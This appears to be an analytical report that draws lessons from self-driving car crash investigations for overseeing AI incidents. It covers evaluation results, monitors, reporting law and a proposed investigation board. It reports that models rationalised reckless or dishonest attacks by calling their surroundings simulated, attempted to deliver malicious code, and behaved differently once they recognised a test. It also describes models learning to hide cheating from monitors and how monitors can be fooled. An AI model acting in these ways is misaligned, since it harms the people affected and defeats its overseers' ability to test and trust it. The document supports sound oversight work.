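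The AI evidence is mixed on whether more capable models behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated more often than less capable Claude models did. One was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly have such files. When Mythos 5 stopped short of a full attack in AISI's scenarios, its reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle rather than scope or harm. Greater skill would remove some of those obstacles. But the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 rarely or never attempted delivery, so capability alone doesn't determine the outcome.

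### Safety statistics and hindsight

Investigators study failures, so their files contain none of the trips on which automated cars prevented a crash. Waymo's overall record looks much better than the cases in this report suggest. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places and on similar roads. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

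Waymo employees carried out the study, but they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The study also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over the distance studied. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average.

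Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the rear-end collision rate of cars driven by people. Her figure covers the industry at an earlier stage, so it doesn't directly contradict the Waymo study. Philip Koopman's objection, that different software drove the earlier miles, applies to both results.

Even if the favourable figures are right, a fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still contain a rule that sends it past stopped school buses. An investigation helps the company find what to repair, while a regulator can use the overall injury rate to help decide whether to allow the fleet.

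General AI has no comparable measure of exposure. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. AISI's rate was nine in 43. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, largely because the tests and the opportunities to go wrong were so different. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but most of those transcripts would have offered little opportunity for such an attack.

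Hindsight is another problem, because a gap looks obvious once somebody has been hurt. It is fairer to ask what people could have known beforehand. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had reason to question its reliance on attentive operators before the Tempe crash. The Waymo engineers who changed a prediction method had less reason to think of school buses.

Anthropic is somewhere between the two. It had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but its tests before release gave no warning of anything this severe. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. That looks important now, but reviewers would have had to pick it out from many other rare oddities. To reduce hindsight bias, an overseer could give reviewers a mixed list of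 rules and behaviours without saying which had preceded an accident, then count how many harmless ones they also flagged.

### Systems that recognise a test

General models are harder to oversee than cars in one respect, because they can detect that they are being tested without being programmed to. Nothing in the crash record suggests that a car behaved better because it recognised a test track. Volkswagen's diesel cars did run cleaner during emissions tests, but only because engineers had written software to detect the tests.

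In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models mentioned this much more often and also attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. That model would misbehave in only 1% of test runs.

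Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave better when it thinks the consequences are real. But an overseer can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model calls its surroundings fake. Mythos 5 made that claim while attacking real systems, and OpenAI has found models describing real internal work as simulated in 0.76% of cases, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

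A track test with a dummy pedestrian is informative if the dummy looks enough like a person to the car's sensors. In a test of a general model, the whole situation has to look real, including the messages from other people. Better simulations will help, but a more capable model may be better at detecting their flaws.

### What overseers could do

The premises hold well enough to justify some specific checks, all of which have costs.

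**Records should let investigators replay what a system did.** Investigators could not judge the effect of Ford's cruise-control rule in the San Antonio crash because data was missing. For a general model, the equivalent record includes everything it read, wrote and did, with the exact version and settings. The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of researchers read the unredacted transcripts. Developers also have to be careful about how they use the model's recorded reasoning in training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about its cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

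**Reviews should cover everything that withholds a safety action.** Uber's braking rules left almost nothing to protect a pedestrian if the operator looked away. In the AI tests, the evaluators had switched off filters that block hacking, with good reason, because Anthropic found that its filters would have stopped each exercise almost immediately. That left isolation from the internet as the safeguard, but it failed in Anthropic's case, and AISI had chosen not to use it.

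Anyone who switches off or weakens a safeguard should record what will protect people in its place and test that it works. The same review should cover training choices, such as penalising a model for asking questions. Reviewing 200 such rules and settings at two hours each would take one person ten weeks, and most of the reviews would find no problem.

**Backups should fail for different reasons.** Cruise's fallback relied on the same faulty tracking as the rest of the car. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks will get past both. But if the same persuasive reasoning causes both to fail, nearly 10% may get through. One monitor could therefore check only a model's actions, while another also checks its reasoning.

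At least some monitors should see the model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Using monitors that see the reasoning alongside monitors that don't costs more and produces more false alarms than using one kind. A network block is more independent than either kind, because the model can't argue its way past it, but it also prevents tests and jobs that need the internet.

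**Repairs need checking after release.** Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. AISI recorded no attempt by Opus 5.5 to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the same calculation as for the buses would put the true rate of such attempts below about 1% with 95% confidence. They were three repetitions of 100 scenarios, so the evidence is somewhat weaker, and it applies only to situations like those tested.

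Anthropic tested one repair in a more controlled way than Uber or Waymo appear to have done. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and finished training it with more alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times. Monitoring real use would provide better evidence but would somewhat reduce users' privacy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for making "staged deployment, live telemetry, incident handling, and recurrent authorization" central to control, while keeping tests before release.

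**AI incidents should have outside investigators.** Cruise chose and paid the law firm that cleared it of intentionally deceiving regulators. To its credit, Anthropic corrected its first explanation within two months, but outsiders had depended on its account until then. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it was investigating a test it had set up itself. Anthropic and AISI have both arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to staff and confidential information. Outside review of this kind is a useful check, but it depends on a company agreeing to it.

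### Reporting duties and an investigation board

EU law requires companies to report some AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

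California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
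- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The 2026 incidents probably fall outside SB 53, because nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. The EU definition covers serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might include an attack in which a model downloaded users' data and deleted records. That definition would be harder to apply to AISI's incident, which caused no reported harm. NHTSA's crash-reporting order similarly did not cover Waymo's school-bus violations. Near misses are often the best chance to find a fault before it injures someone. A duty to report them would need a clear threshold, or the agency would receive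 thousands of trivial cases.

A reporting duty also doesn't guarantee an investigation. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, inspired partly by the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review plans, monitor systems in use and analyse major failures. Cummings puts more weight on regulation, with agencies setting operating limits and issuing permits. The two ideas are compatible, as road safety already shows. The NTSB investigates and NHTSA regulates, so investigators don't have to defend their own earlier regulatory decisions.

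The US has already tried a similar board for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone networks. An AI board would need a firmer legal basis that gives it power to obtain transcripts and model versions and protects its members from dismissal during an inquiry. The NTSB's rule that keeps its reports out of damages suits would also be worth copying, because companies may be more candid if their answers can't be used against them in those suits.

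The NTSB usually takes a year or more to complete a full investigation, which would be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by October AISI was comparing it with successors. A board for AI would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks and require developers to preserve the version involved, so that investigators could still run it after the company had replaced it.
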